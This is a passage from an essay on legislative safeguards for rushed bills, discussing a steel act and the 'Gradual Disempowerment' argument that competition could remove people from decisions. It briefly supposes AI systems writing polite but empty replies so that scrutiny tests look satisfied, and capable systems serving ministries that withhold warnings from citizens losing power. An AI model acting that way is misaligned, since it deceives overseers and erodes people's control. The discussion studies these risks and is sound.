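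The steel act does surprisingly well on the first test. Members had nearly two hours to read its five pages, which takes ten minutes. It does badly on the second because outsiders had almost no time to respond on a Saturday morning. On the third, peers got promises instead of the legal safeguards they had asked for.

The last test reveals the most about this act, which lets a minister give a steel company binding instructions without Parliament's approval and makes disobeying them a crime. Parliament debated and passed the bill, and thereby allowed the executive to bypass it later. A 30-day timetable would make such clauses tempting, since leaving a hard question to a minister saves days of bargaining. The Constitution Committee objects to governments seeking powers simply because they haven't yet decided on a policy.

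Legislatures could game these tests. An AI system could write a polite reply to every objection in seconds, which would satisfy anyone who only counted replies. The observer should pick a few objections at random and ask the people who made them whether the replies dealt with their points.

### Would the safeguards survive competition?

A legislature may adopt all these safeguards and then find them too slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which David Duvenaud co-wrote, explains why this could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work and make decisions. As AI takes over more of that work, they need people less, and those that remove people from decisions gain an advantage, so the others have to follow or fall behind.

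If the argument is right, the timetable for the 30-day bill would shrink through a series of small cuts. Preparation takes four days, which leaves the other 26 for people. If the legislature cuts those 26 days by a fifth each year to keep up with a rival country, about eight and a half remain after five years and fewer than three after ten. No single cut would look like the end of deliberation. The rules might even remain formally in place, much as the Lords have kept their 1715 standing order but suspend it on request.

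At the Seoul workshop, someone from the Cooperative AI Foundation asked Duvenaud why this prediction should fare better than Thomas Malthus's. Malthus predicted that population would outrun the food supply, but the invention of synthetic fertiliser proved him wrong. According to the foundation, Duvenaud puts the chance that things go well at about one in five.

Fertiliser made food cheaper to produce, and AI can similarly reduce the time and effort that democratic control takes. It could cut the 100-day bill to 64 days without shortening hearings, bargaining or debate. But the saving is limited because people still need time to listen and think, while a rival that removes people altogether has no such limit. The objection therefore holds only while the delay from involving people harms a country less than the mistakes they prevent would. That could be true for a long time, since bad laws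 are expensive and businesses value rules that don't change every week.

Others reply that AI systems that do what their users want would warn people that they were losing influence and help them resist. This is plausible if citizens have such systems of their own, but less reassuring if most of the capable systems work for ministries and companies, which may not want people warned. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A government that kept passing disastrous laws might well provoke an interruption, though voters would still need enough power to demand one.

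Some critics accept much of the argument about competition but expect a few people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says the paper it discusses usefully explains how competition could contribute to this concentration of power. If this is the likelier danger, the opposition would be among the first to lose out, so it has a strong reason to defend the safeguards.

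Safeguards will probably last only if somebody gains from enforcing them. Disclosure and named responsibility inconvenience all legislators, so every party may let them lapse. But an opposition with good tools and a guaranteed three-day pause can embarrass the government by finding a mistake, so it will object if anyone tries to take either away. Writing the pause into a constitution would also help, because a majority in a hurry couldn't suspend it alone.
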